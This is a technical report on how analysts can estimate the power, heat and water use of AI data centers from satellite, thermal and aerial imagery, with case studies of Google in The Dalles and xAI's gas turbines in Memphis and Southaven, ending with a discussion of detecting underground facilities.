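The example correction is for a camera 350 feet (107 metres) above the tower, with pixels 13 centimetres wide. Satellites have much larger pixels. The Department of Energy tested what satellites could do using the Multispectral Thermal Imager, whose pixels are 5 metres wide in visible light and 20 metres wide in the thermal bands. A tower throat 5.5 metres across fills 6% of a 20-metre pixel, so exhaust 10 °C warmer than its surroundings would raise the pixel's temperature by about 0.6 °C.

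The satellite was better suited to large bodies of warm water. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* lists the five nuclear and other power plants the satellite observed, most of which released their heat into lakes, canals or the sea. One of the five, the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, has giant concrete towers without fans. The satellite collected 10 to 33 clear images of these cooling systems over about two years, or one every three to ten weeks. Garrett concludes that continuous monitoring with thermal images is not feasible from satellites or aircraft, and suggests using simulations to fill the gaps.

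HotSat-2's 3.5-metre pixels are a big improvement, but a 5.5-metre throat is still less than two pixels wide. For cases like this, the Savannah River software can use the average temperature of the throat, the deck and the shroud (the short cylinder around the fan), and calculate how much of each the camera can see. Once the camera is about 45 degrees from vertical, the shroud typically hides the throat completely, and the heat estimate becomes much more uncertain. HotSat-2's images would therefore show little or none of the throat when the satellite tilts furthest from vertical.

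### Estimating heat from the size of a vapor plume

An ordinary camera can also help estimate a tower's heat output. When moist exhaust meets cooler air, some of the vapor condenses into a white plume, which disappears once it mixes with enough dry air. In the same weather, a tower that sheds more heat produces a larger plume.

Savannah River researchers tried to measure plume volumes at Plant Vogtle with camcorders in three positions. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* (2000) reports that the measured volumes were typically 20 to 30% larger than the simulated ones, and one was twice as large. Using the Multispectral Thermal Imager instead would have required a large, stable plume, two views of it and its shadow on the ground.

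In a later test with better equipment, Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues set up eight cameras on the ground around a 12-fan cooling tower at a gas power plant in the southeastern United States (*Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*, *Atmosphere*, 2023). A neural network outlined the plume in each photograph. A second program divided the air above the tower into small cubes and removed every cube that appeared clear from any camera. The remaining cubes gave the plume's volume.

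For each of 289 plumes, the researchers raised the exhaust temperature in a simulation until the simulated plume was as large as the real one, then calculated the heat output. The calculated output averaged 343 MW, 9% below the measured 378 MW. They report an average error of 6 to 12%, depending on the weather data.

Estimates from single plumes were much less reliable, with a typical error of 103 MW, more than a quarter of the average output. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels* (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024) reports that errors for the same 289 plumes ranged from 0.01% to 118%. Many of these errors were random, so averaging 50 plumes was almost as accurate as averaging all 289.

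Averaging does not remove errors in the weather data. A 1 °C error in the assumed gap between the air temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which moisture starts to condense) changes the average estimated heat output by 17%. The average was 2% too low with data from six airports at urban or military sites, and 21% too low with data from five rural airports. The researchers don't know why the results differed. Someone who did not already know the plant's output could not have told which airports to trust, so 21% is a more realistic error for a new site than 6 to 12%.

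A neural network that combined the plume model with plant and weather data did much better on single plumes, accounting for more than 95% of the variation in output. However, it was trained on the plant's own records, which an outside analyst would not have. Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont say it still needs testing at other sites.

The tower is a reasonable stand-in for a data center's cooling tower. Its fans are 10 metres across and each removes 33 to 58 MW, about the same heat per square metre of fan as at Omaha. But the plant's fans all run at one speed, so their air flow is easier to determine than at a data center with variable-speed fans. The plant also sheds 400 to 700 MW, more than most data centers. The Vogtle studies found that simulations were less accurate for small plumes and in gusty wind.

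The weather and surroundings are a worse match. The plant is in a humid region with average winds of only about 1 metre per second. In a dry place such as Phoenix, a plume would evaporate sooner, and on a hot afternoon there might be none, even though the towers would be evaporating the most water then. The simulation also assumes flat ground without obstacles, whereas a data center's towers usually stand beside a large building. *Condensation Modeling of Plume from a Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower* (2022) lists nearby buildings among the things that make plumes hard to predict.

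There is also the practical objection that an inspector with permission to put eight cameras around a data center could probably get permission to read its water meter.

### From heat to water

Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, so

evaporation = heat removed by evaporation / 2.4 million joules per kilogram

If 100 MW leaves entirely by evaporation, the tower loses about 42 kilograms of water a second, or 3,600 cubic metres a day. The makeup water has to replace this loss and also the water that the operator drains to limit the buildup of minerals. If C is the number of times more concentrated the minerals are in the drained water than in the fresh supply, then

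makeup = evaporation × C / (C − 1)

The formula follows from two balances. Makeup water equals evaporation plus drainage, and the minerals entering with the makeup water equal those leaving through the drain, so makeup is C times drainage. The formula ignores the small amount of water that blows away as droplets.

| C | Evaporation (m³ per day) | Drained (m³ per day) | Makeup (m³ per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
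| 2 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| 4 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| 8 | 3,600 | 514 | 4,114 |

C affects water use most when it is low. Raising it from 2 to 4 saves 2,400 cubic metres a day, but raising it from 4 to 8 saves fewer than 700. An analyst who doesn't know C but can assume it is between 3 and 8 will misestimate water use by about 15% at most.

Some of the heat warms the air directly instead of evaporating water. In the earlier example of a fan removing 14 MW, evaporation accounts for about four-fifths of the heat. At that share, a 100 MW tower would evaporate about 2,900 cubic metres of water a day and need 3,800 of makeup water at a C of 4. Evaporation's share is smaller on cold days, when the air can absorb more heat directly, and larger on hot, dry days.

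The results of these simple formulas correspond to between 1.6 and 2 litres per kilowatt-hour. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 1.9 litres per kilowatt-hour of facility electricity for data centers with water-cooled chillers.

An analyst who has only counted fans can use the formulas to calculate the most water a site could need. The seven towers beside Google's building in Omaha, with an estimated capacity of 210 MW, could use about 10,000 cubic metres a day if C is 4. If the building has only the 79 MW of IT power that Epoch AI lists, the figure would be closer to 4,000.

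### Intakes, ponds and buried pipes

Images can show where a site gets its water and what it does with its wastewater. An intake on a riverbank or a water treatment plant next to the towers suggests evaporative cooling. Storage ponds are visible even in free satellite images, but their size indicates how long a site could run without new water, not how much it uses. A one-hectare pond 4 metres deep holds about eight days of makeup water for a 100 MW site at a C of 4.

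Drain ponds can be more revealing. Most operators in towns can send drained water to a sewer, but some at remote desert sites may have to let it evaporate from ponds. If a pond loses 5 millimetres a day, disposing of 1,200 cubic metres a day takes 24 hectares of water surface. Ponds that large would be hard to hide, and their area would give a rough estimate of the drainage. The analyst would still have to assume a value for C to estimate heat from drainage, and a wrong assumption matters much more here. Drainage of 1,200 cubic metres a day could correspond to 67 MW of heat removed by evaporation at a C of 3, or 233 MW at a C of 8.

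The water supply is much easier to miss. At an ordinary flow speed of 1.5 metres a second, a buried pipe 22 centimetres wide can carry all the makeup water for a 100 MW site. Once grass has grown over the trench, nothing on the surface shows whether the pipe is full or empty. Groundwater wells are just as hard to assess, because a well may be only a capped pipe or a small shed, and an image doesn't show how fast the pump is running.

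### Google's water in The Dalles

The best public figures for a large evaporatively cooled site come from The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,200 people where Google has several data centers. The city claimed that Google's water use was a trade secret and sued The Oregonian to stop the newspaper from obtaining the figures. *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* (Rogoway, 2022) reports that the city gave up after 13 months and released ten years of records. Google had paid more than $100,000 toward the city's legal costs. *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026) says that the newspaper sued the city, but The Oregonian's own account is more likely to be right.

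The figures for 2012 and 2024 come from Ehrlich's *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate* (2026), and the 2025 figure comes from OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026). The last column is calculated from the water use.

| Year | Google's water use (million gallons) | Cubic metres per day | Share of the city's water | Average heat removed by evaporation |
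|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 | 1,100 | 12% | 23 MW |
| 2021 | 355 | 3,700 | 29% | 79 MW |
| 2024 | 434 | 4,500 | About a third | 97 MW |
| 2025 | Nearly 550 | 5,700 | Nearly 40% | 123 MW |

The sources agree with one another. OregonLive reports a 26% rise in 2025, and adding 26% to the 2024 figure gives 547 million gallons.

Google's figures help provide the value of C that the heat calculation needs. Google (2023) says that it consumed almost 275 million gallons in The Dalles in 2021, when the city supplied 355 million. If Google drained the other 80 million, then C was about 4.4, and the table uses that value for every year. If evaporation also carried four-fifths of the heat, the towers removed an average of about 120 MW in 2024 and 150 MW in 2025. Unlike a fan count, these rough figures measure heat that the site actually produced, though they leave out any heat that bypassed the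 towers.

Satellite images could not have provided these numbers. They can show vapor rising from the towers, which confirms that the site uses evaporative cooling. They may also show the two storage tanks and the pump stations that Google agreed in 2021 to pay for, as part of a $28.5 million deal that included two wells. But this equipment belongs to the city's water system, and images can't show how much of the water in a shared pipe goes to Google. They also can't show the water that the project stores underground in the rainy season for use in drier months, or the more than 100 million additional gallons a year that Google says the project gives the community.

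The Dalles wants to raise a dam and expand its reservoir from about 900 to 3,000 acre-feet (1.1 to 3.7 million cubic metres). City officials say that the population is growing and that Google is not a factor, while an environmental group says Google is the main source of demand. Images could show the higher dam but not how much of the demand comes from Google.

### Why dry cooling breaks the link

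Water use is a good guide to heat output only if the heat leaves by evaporation. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid put the direct water use of data centers with air-cooled chillers at about 0.03 litres per kilowatt-hour, roughly a sixtieth of the figure for water-cooled chillers. A 100 MW facility would use about 70 cubic metres a day with air-cooled chillers and 4,600 with water-cooled ones.

At the same rate, the Stargate data center in Abilene would use about 850 cubic metres of water a day at its full 1,176 MW. That is about a seventh of what Google used in The Dalles in 2025, for nearly eight times as much power, so ranking the two sites' power by their water use would give the wrong order.

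The term "closed-loop cooling" can be misleading, because a closed loop still has to release its heat outdoors. A site that does this with a dry cooler uses very little water, but one with a cooling tower can use as much as an older data center. For liquid-cooled servers, Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's figures imply about 0.14 litres per kilowatt-hour with dry coolers that use some water in hot weather, and 1.75 with a system based on water-cooled chillers. A company's statement that it uses liquid or closed-loop cooling is therefore not enough to estimate its water use.

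Any estimate of the percentage of data centers that use dry cooling would be a guess. Abilene and Fairwater, two of the largest AI data centers, use air-cooled equipment, but Omaha and Horinger use cooling towers and Colossus uses both. These well-known sites are not a representative sample. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid compare ten cooling designs without estimating how many data centers use each one, and they describe companies' water reporting as limited and inconsistent. Dry cooling is practical for the largest AI sites, but some data centers planned in 2026 could still need millions of gallons of water a day at their summer peak.

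Low water use is therefore a poor indicator of how much computing a site does. The City of Hillsboro, also in Oregon, reports in its data center fact sheet that data centers there used about 111 million gallons in 2025, a fifth of Google's total in The Dalles. Without knowing how they are cooled, an analyst cannot tell whether they have less computing power or cooling that uses less water.

Dry cooling can shift some of the evidence from the data center to the power plant that supplies the extra electricity, which may have cooling towers of its own. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid estimate that generating a kilowatt-hour uses 1.17 litres of water at a gas plant and 2.2 at a coal plant, far more than an air-cooled data center uses on site. But a power plant on a shared grid serves many customers, so analysts can infer little about any one of them from the plant's water use.

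Some sites use dry cooling for most of the year and evaporate water only on the hottest days. Their annual water use may look negligible even though their use on a July afternoon is close to that of a site with cooling towers. An analyst would need daily or at least monthly water records for these sites, and should compare them with the weather before drawing conclusions about the servers.

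## Reading power lines, substations and on-site generators

Water records reveal little about a dry-cooled data center, but such a site needs at least as much electricity as a water-cooled one. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so analysts can use the site's power lines, transformers and generators to make a second estimate of the heat its coolers must remove.

This estimate is partly independent of the one from cooling equipment. For example, mistaking dry condensers for cooling towers, as Epoch AI did at Fairwater, doesn't affect a count of transformers. If each estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.4 and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two is accurate to within a factor of about 1.27. The real improvement is smaller because a developer gives the same planned load to the utility and the cooling engineers, so both estimates will be too high if the computers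 never arrive.

### Line voltage and capacity

Utilities keep the land beneath high-voltage lines clear of trees. In woodland, a cleared strip 45 metres wide spans four or five pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, so an analyst can follow a new line to its end and work out roughly when the clearing began. In farmland or desert there may be no visible strip, and the analyst needs sharper images to find the pylons.

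Power travels along three conductors, or three bundles of conductors, which together make one circuit. The power a circuit carries is

power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor

The power factor of a modern data center is close to 1. The current is limited because it heats the conductors and makes them sag. A common conductor about 28 millimetres thick can carry around 900 amperes in summer. The table applies the formula to typical American designs at that current. Real ratings vary with the conductor and the weather.

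| Line voltage | Usual width of cleared strip | Conductors per bundle | Approximate capacity of one circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 kV | 20 m | 1 | 110 MW |
| 138 kV | 30 m | 1 | 215 MW |
| 230 kV | 40 m | 1 | 360 MW |
| 345 kV | 45 m | 2 | 1,080 MW |
| 500 kV | 55 m | 3 | 2,340 MW |

The conductors are too thin to measure from orbit, but the gaps between them are not. On pylons that hold the conductors side by side, the gap is around 5 metres at 138 kV, 8 at 345 kV and 10 at 500 kV. The pylon's height is another clue, and on level ground its shadow is enough to calculate it:

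height = shadow length × tangent of the sun's elevation

A tall pylon may carry two lower-voltage circuits stacked one above the other, so height can be a misleading guide to voltage. Mistaking a 230 kV line for a 345 kV line would triple the capacity estimate. A drone photograph can usually identify the voltage by showing the conductor bundles and the insulators, which are roughly twice as long at 345 kV as at 138 kV.

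Even a correct reading of a line's capacity gives only an upper limit on the power a site draws from it. Large customers usually have at least two circuits so that one can fail without a blackout. Two 138 kV circuits could carry 430 MW, but a site that must keep running on either one can use only 215 MW. The utility may also have built for a later expansion, or the line may continue to other customers. The limit applies only to power from the grid, so a site with its own generators could use more, and an analyst who overlooks a buried cable could set the limit too low.

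### Substations, visible and hidden

Transformers usually give a tighter limit than the line, because they are expensive and the buyer chooses them for an expected load. Their size is a clue to their rating. The voltage a transformer can handle grows with the cross-section of its iron core, and the current with the cross-section of its windings, so for similar designs

power rating ∝ length⁴

For a transformer 8 metres long, a measuring error of one pixel changes the estimated rating by about 16% with 30-centimetre pixels and 27% with 50-centimetre pixels. Radiators and oil tanks vary between manufacturers, so size comparisons work best between transformers of the same make. A site may also have spare capacity. With three 75 MW transformers, it may plan to use only 150 MW so that it can keep running if one fails.

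This method fails when the substation is indoors, as many are in China and the Gulf. The Federation of American Scientists gives several reasons for putting one inside, including protection from the heat, less noise and the use of gas-insulated switchgear, which is compact enough to fit easily into a building. Near Khazna's site in Ajman, the local utility's power station is in a white-roofed rectangular building that looks much like a small warehouse. An analyst can look for power lines that end at such a building and can also check older images taken before it had a roof.

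Buried cables are harder to assess. A single 230 kV cable circuit carrying 1,000 amperes delivers almost 400 MW through a trench a metre or two wide. An overhead line normally goes underground at a tall frame or pole with conductors running down to the ground. But if the cable starts inside a city substation and ends inside the data center, only images taken during the weeks of digging will show it.

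### Mapping the grid by computer

Following power lines by eye is practical for one site but not for a whole country. Development Seed, a mapping company, used machine learning to help the World Bank map high-voltage grids. It found that pylons became recognizable only at about 0.5 metres per pixel, so it had to handle nearly a hundred million image tiles. If the tiles were the standard 256 pixels wide, they covered roughly 1.6 million square kilometres, an area about a fifth the size of the contiguous United States.

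Downloading the images took two to five times as long as analyzing them, and the team ran tens of thousands of downloads in parallel.

Pylons are easier to map than cooling towers because they stand in lines, so a person can see where a line runs even if a detection program misses several pylons. Development Seed noted that a sample of the tiles would often be enough to show the lines on a map. To find data centers, an analyst could look for places where a new line ends at a large building. These sites would be heavy electricity users, and the analyst would still have to check them for cooling equipment.

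### Gas turbines and pipelines

Some data centers have no grid connection to find. *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, by the energy data company Cleanview, describes a Vantage site in Virginia that has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the local utility could not connect it for many years. Cleanview counts four data centers that developers completed with their own power plants in 18 months, with a combined capacity of 2 GW. It expects the total to reach 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later.

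Satellite images have helped show which announced projects are being built. The developer Fermi America says on its website that its Project Matador is under construction, but Cleanview found no noticeable building work there for months.

From above, a gas turbine looks larger than a backup generator and has a round exhaust stack. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists also identified square gray air-inlet filters beside the stacks and, beyond them, structures shaped like mushroom caps. The turbines stand in rows and all face the same way.

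Thermal images are much more useful for turbines than for coolers. A simple gas turbine's exhaust is around 500 °C, and at a wavelength of 4.5 micrometres a surface that hot emits about 700 times as much radiation as one at 27 °C. An analyst can therefore count the hot turbines and multiply by their rating to get the most power they could be producing. The stack's temperature is a poor guide to load, because exhaust is still very hot at half power.

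Gas turbines also need a fuel supply, so a fresh trench leading to a site is a good early sign of on-site generation. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reports that xAI built its own gas main for its Memphis turbines. The trench shows little about the amount of power unless the pipe is still lying beside it, because even a large plant needs only a narrow pipe. A 1,000 MW plant that turns 35% of the gas's energy into electricity burns about 75 cubic metres of gas a second, measured at normal air pressure. At 50 times that pressure and a speed of 10 metres a second, all of it fits through a pipe 44 centimetres wide.

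### Colossus: the grid supply

xAI built Colossus in a former Electrolux factory in an industrial park, which already had heavy power connections. The Federation of American Scientists identified three substations around it in a satellite image from October 19, 2025. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published its own labeled image of two of them in July 2024, giving 8 MW for the one to the northeast and 150 MW for a future one to the northwest. The third, to the southeast, is about the same size as the second, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

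The utility's statements support the inference. In May 2025 it said that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150 MW through a new substation. But the utility published this five months before the satellite took the image, so the test was not blind. The comparison also relied on a known figure for the neighboring substation. Without either piece of information, an analyst would have had to start from the transformers.

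The Federation calls the estimate only marginally accurate because the northwestern substation was delivering 142 MW instead of 150. That seems too harsh. xAI drew the other 8 MW of its 150 MW from the northeastern substation, so the 142 MW is xAI's draw from the northwestern substation, which may be able to supply more. The northeastern substation may likewise be able to supply more than 8 MW. It predates the data center and may also serve neighboring factories, in which case its size is a poor guide to xAI's share.

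The three substations add up to about 300 MW, which matches the site's published capacity and falls within the 200 to 500 MW range estimated from its cooling equipment. But the site may need more than 300 MW at peak. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports more than 220,000 Nvidia chips there. If they draw as much power as H100s, they need about 310 MW of IT power, or 430 MW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4, which is more than the grid supply could meet alone. The published 300 MW may therefore be the amount the utility agreed to deliver, with on-site turbines supplying the rest at busy times.

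### Counting turbines in Memphis

The turbines arrived before most of the grid supply. At least 16, with a capacity of 105 MW, were on site by June 12, 2024, according to Pallone (2026), a letter to Elon Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee. The county health department held that temporary turbines did not need air permits.

In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents community groups, obtained aerial photographs. Its *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) reports 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW, about the same as a nearby utility power plant. With its 150 MW grid supply, the site could then have drawn up to 572 MW, well above the top of the cooling-based range. It almost certainly used less, because its coolers had to remove the heat from all the power it used, whether from the grid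 or the turbines.

The Federation of American Scientists says local authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. The law center and Pallone give a different account, and their dates make it more convincing. xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines on January 3, 2025, and the county issued it on July 2. No turbines had permits when the airplane flew over.

The number of turbines running soon mattered more than the number on the site. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the 35 were on and that xAI was storing the others there. The company's pending application also listed 15. The law center then sent up a photographer with a handheld thermal camera, and The Guardian's *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer* (2025) reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat.

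The thermal pictures are strong evidence that far more than 15 turbines were running at the time. A turbine stays warm for some hours after it stops, but xAI is unlikely to have just switched off 18 of them. The two cold units show that sunlight alone did not make the turbines look hot. The pictures cannot show what was running on the day the mayor had in mind, or exactly how much power the turbines were producing. At the fleet's average of 12 MW each, 33 turbines could produce nearly 400 MW and 15 could produce 180 MW, but some may have been at part load. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* later described video of the exhaust, which is further evidence that the turbines were in use.

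xAI, the mayor and the health department did not answer The Guardian's questions about the pictures. In June, Fortune (2025) carried a statement from xAI that its temporary units complied with all applicable laws. Willison (2025) quotes a consultant for the company who gave the reasoning, which was that "temporary sources can be in place for up to 364 days a year" without a permit. Neither reply disputes the count of hot turbines.

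When the county approved the 15 permanent turbines in July, xAI promised advanced pollution controls, and the Greater Memphis Chamber described the units as emergency backup, as WREG reported. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, a copy of an Ars Technica article, reports that imaging showed 24 turbines at the site, more than the permit covered. By October 19, the Federation of American Scientists could see only 12.

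The Federation concludes that the October image proves xAI changed its behavior and was operating fewer turbines than the permit allowed. The image supports the count, but an ordinary photograph does not show which turbines were operating or whether they had the required pollution controls. The image also covers only one site. A lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center told Scientific American that the temporary turbines disappeared from Memphis around the time similar ones began appearing across the state line in Mississippi.

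### The power plant in Southaven

Those machines supply power to Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center. The data center is in Tennessee and the power plant is in Southaven, Mississippi, so an analyst who looked only at the land around the data center would miss its main source of power. The plant is also hard to see from the street because black fabric covers the fence and trees stand behind it.

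In late January 2026, a reporter for the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal drone from the backyard of a house across the road from the plant, with the owner's permission. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that 15 of the plant's 27 turbines were running without permits. According to Gillies's *Inside the reporting*, the newsroom checked the count with three specialists, including a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It also obtained emails between xAI's consultants and the state regulator that confirmed the total of 27.

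This is better evidence than most thermal surveys of data centers provide, because independent records support part of it. Public records showed that at least 18 of the turbines had run at some point since November. Both figures can be correct, because a plant with spare units rarely runs them all at once. Floodlight's drone also recorded some of the permitted turbines running at Colossus 1, but the city was still recovering from a winter storm, so the footage does not show whether xAI used them only as emergency backup.

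xAI did not respond to Floodlight. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality said that state law classified the turbines as portable units and exempted them from permits for a temporary period. The EPA had written two weeks earlier that it treats even portable turbines as stationary sources of pollution.

The fleet then more than doubled. The state regulator counted 46 temporary turbines in May, 60 in June and 69 by July, according to Scientific American. Pallone, citing court filings, says 57 were on site by May 9, which is hard to reconcile with the regulator's May count. A dated aerial photograph could show which count was right.

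| Site and date | Turbines | Total capacity | Average per turbine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, June 2024 | At least 16 | 105 MW | 7 MW |
| Colossus 1, April 2025 | 35 | 422 MW | 12 MW |
| Southaven, June 2026 | 60 | At least 1,445 MW | 24 MW |
| Southaven, July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | 26 MW |
| Southaven, permanent plant | 41 | About 1,200 MW | 29 MW |

The average turbine in the planned permanent plant is more than four times as powerful as those that arrived in 2024. An estimate based on the number of turbines, without identifying their model, could therefore be as far off as one from any of the cooling methods. The 12 turbines visible in Memphis in October 2025 would supply about 145 MW if their average output matched the earlier fleet's, or 310 MW if it matched Southaven's.

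Spare capacity adds to the uncertainty. Scientific American reports an estimate that Colossus 2 has more than twice as many chips as Colossus 1. If it has 440,000 chips, and each needs as much power as the B200s at Abilene, the whole facility would draw around 1,290 MW at its peak. The turbines could supply 38% more than that. Some turbines may be spares, some may not yet have been connected in July, and the chip estimate may be too low.

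By late 2026 xAI had become part of SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had taken the dispute to court in April, and the federal government had asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the lawsuit threatened AI innovation and national security. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the judge denied the request in October. On October 30 she also rejected the company's motion to dismiss, and Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. She has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

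Images could show whether the temporary turbines leave on schedule. In July 2026 the state agreed that 13 of the oldest could stay until the end of the year, with the rest leaving in stages as the permanent plant starts up. The 42 that arrived in 2026 may remain into 2027, the newest until July. If the company keeps to the timetable, the number of temporary turbines should fall to about 42 early in 2027. The total number on site might not fall, because at least 27 permanent turbines were already under construction in July 2026. An analyst would therefore have to distinguish the temporary units on trailers from the permanent ones on foundations.

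### The same power feed at an aluminum smelter

A large power supply does not by itself identify a data center. Smelters make aluminum by passing electric current through molten salts, which takes about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne. A smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws around 800 MW day and night, more than twice the grid supply of Colossus 1. The pylons and transformers that serve it could also serve a very large data center.

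Electricity records might not be enough to identify an AI data center either. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that data centers draw unusually steady power, but so do smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. They judge that a utility would notice a constant 10 MW load but could not tell from its size that the customer was running AI.

Cooling equipment is a better way to tell a smelter from a data center. Nearly half of a smelter's electricity ends up as chemical energy in the metal, and much of the rest escapes as hot air through roof vents along halls that can be a kilometre long. An 800 MW data center must shed almost all of its power as heat, which takes thousands of fans or a large bank of cooling towers.

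A cryptocurrency mine would look like a data center, since it has both the power feed and the fans. Riot's bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, stands on the site of a former Alcoa aluminum smelter, which already had a large power supply. A map of the transmission lines would have shown little sign that computers had replaced the smelter.

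## Detecting underground and disguised facilities

A government could conceal a data center at an old industrial site like the one at Rockdale, or inside a mountain. Either choice removes some of the evidence analysts normally rely on, but each has drawbacks.

| Location of the computers | What images miss | What may still show | Cost to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tunnels | Halls, indoor cooling equipment | Excavated rock, entrances, roads, power feed, air shafts or water pipes | Years of digging, and a long way to move the heat |
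| Old mine or bunker | The same, and the digging | New power feed, air shafts or water pipes, traffic | Few suitable places, with a layout someone else chose |
| Ordinary industrial building | The building's purpose | Coolers, generators and power feed too large for it | Little beyond normal construction |
| Working factory | The purpose of much of its power and heat | Coolers that production doesn't need, low output for the power used | Power and space taken from production |
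| Existing data center | Nearly everything | Changes to the cooling or power supply, if any | Ordinary computing displaced |

None of these choices reduces the amount of heat.

### Why rock cannot absorb the heat

A mountain might seem able to soak up a data center's heat. Rock does absorb heat, but slowly, and the rate drops as the rock near the tunnel warms. Suppose the air in a tunnel keeps the walls 30 °C warmer than the surrounding rock. After a time t, the heat flowing into each square metre of a flat wall is

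heat flow = k × ΔT / √(π α t)

Here k is the thermal conductivity of the rock, about 3 watts per metre per degree, and ΔT is the 30 °C difference. The diffusivity α, which describes how fast heat spreads through the rock, is about 1.2 millionths of a square metre per second for granite.

| Time since the computers started | Heat flow (watts per square metre) | Wall area needed for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
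| 1 day | 158 | 0.6 km² |
| 1 month | 29 | 3.5 km² |
| 1 year | 8 | 12 km² |
| 10 years | 2.6 | 38 km² |

A round tunnel sheds somewhat more heat per square metre than a flat wall because the heat spreads outward in all directions. For a tunnel 15 metres across, the heat flow after a year is about 14 watts per square metre. A 100 MW facility would still need about 150 kilometres of tunnel, spaced widely enough that the tunnels did not warm one another. Groundwater moving through cracks could carry away more heat, but would take it to a spring, a river or the sea.

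The hillside above an underground facility looks normal in a thermal image because rock conducts heat slowly. A 30 °C temperature difference across 100 metres of rock drives less than 1 watt per square metre to the surface. This would warm the ground by less than 0.1 °C, and the warming would take decades to appear. An analyst should therefore look for the places where air or water carries the heat out.

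If the heat leaves in air, a 100 MW facility needs 8,000 cubic metres of air a second. At a speed of 10 metres a second, that flow would fill eight exhaust shafts, each 11 metres across, and the incoming air would need another eight. Smaller openings do not rule out a site, since cooling towers inside the mountain would need only about a sixth as much air. Their moist exhaust could form a visible plume on cool days, though.

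The mouth of an 11-metre-wide shaft spans three HotSat-2 pixels, which makes it a better thermal target than a cooling-tower fan. Working mines and road tunnels also have exhaust shafts, and in winter the air from them is warmer than the air outside. Mines are easier to distinguish from data centers in summer, when air from a shallow mine is usually cooler than the outdoor air but a data center's exhaust is still warmer. This comparison works less well for deep mines, which can be hot all year.

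Heat carried away by water is much easier to miss. A flow of 2.4 cubic metres a second, warmed by 10 °C, carries 100 MW and fits in a buried pipe 1.4 metres wide. An analyst would have to look for the warm water where it comes out.

An underground site could also generate its own electricity, which would leave no power line to follow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites US naval reactors, some of which produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and concludes that a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly. But a reactor converts only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a 100 MW facility with its reactor underground would have to release roughly 300 MW of heat.

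### The traces of tunnelling

Digging out an underground hall produces a lot of broken rock, called spoil. A hall with 30,000 square metres of floor and a 15-metre ceiling has a volume of 450,000 cubic metres. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the spoil would make around 34,000 truckloads of 20 cubic metres each. Piled 10 metres high, it would cover nearly 7 hectares, or about 675 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. The work also requires a road for the trucks, a tunnel entrance (a portal), and electricity for the diggers long before any computers arrive.

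Radar satellites can sometimes detect the ground settling above a tunnel. The satellite passes the same place twice, and a computer compares the phase of the echoes, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle:

ground movement = wavelength × change in phase / 4π

The European Sentinel-1 satellites use a wavelength of 5.5 centimetres, so a full cycle of phase corresponds to 2.8 centimetres of movement toward or away from the satellite. Analysts can measure movement of a few millimetres a year with a long series of images over bare ground or buildings.

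Radar can measure sinking ground precisely enough to detect a shallow tunnel under a city, but often not one inside a mountain. By a standard engineering rule, a 15-metre tunnel dug 30 metres down in soft ground lowers the surface by about 5 centimetres if the ground closes in by 1% of the tunnel's volume. In hard rock 200 metres down, where the ground might close in by 0.1%, the same rule gives less than a millimetre. The rule was made for soft ground, so the second figure is only a rough guide. Trees also make the measurement harder because their leaves and branches change between passes. Radar is more useful for watching a spoil heap grow by several metres.

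Analysts can detect all these traces only if they have an image from the right time. Vegetation can cover a spoil heap within a few years, and a contractor may use the rock for a road or a harbor. If a country agreed to monitoring after the digging was finished, analysts would have only archived images, and someone would need a reason to examine the valley where the site was dug. The evidence is even weaker for a facility in an old mine, because the earlier mining does explain the spoil, portal and road.

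The search area is also large. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) estimates that a human analyst can review about 100 square kilometres of imagery a day. At that rate, one person would need about 13 working years to review mainland Norway once. A program could look for new spoil heaps much faster, but it would also flag quarries, mines and road tunnels.

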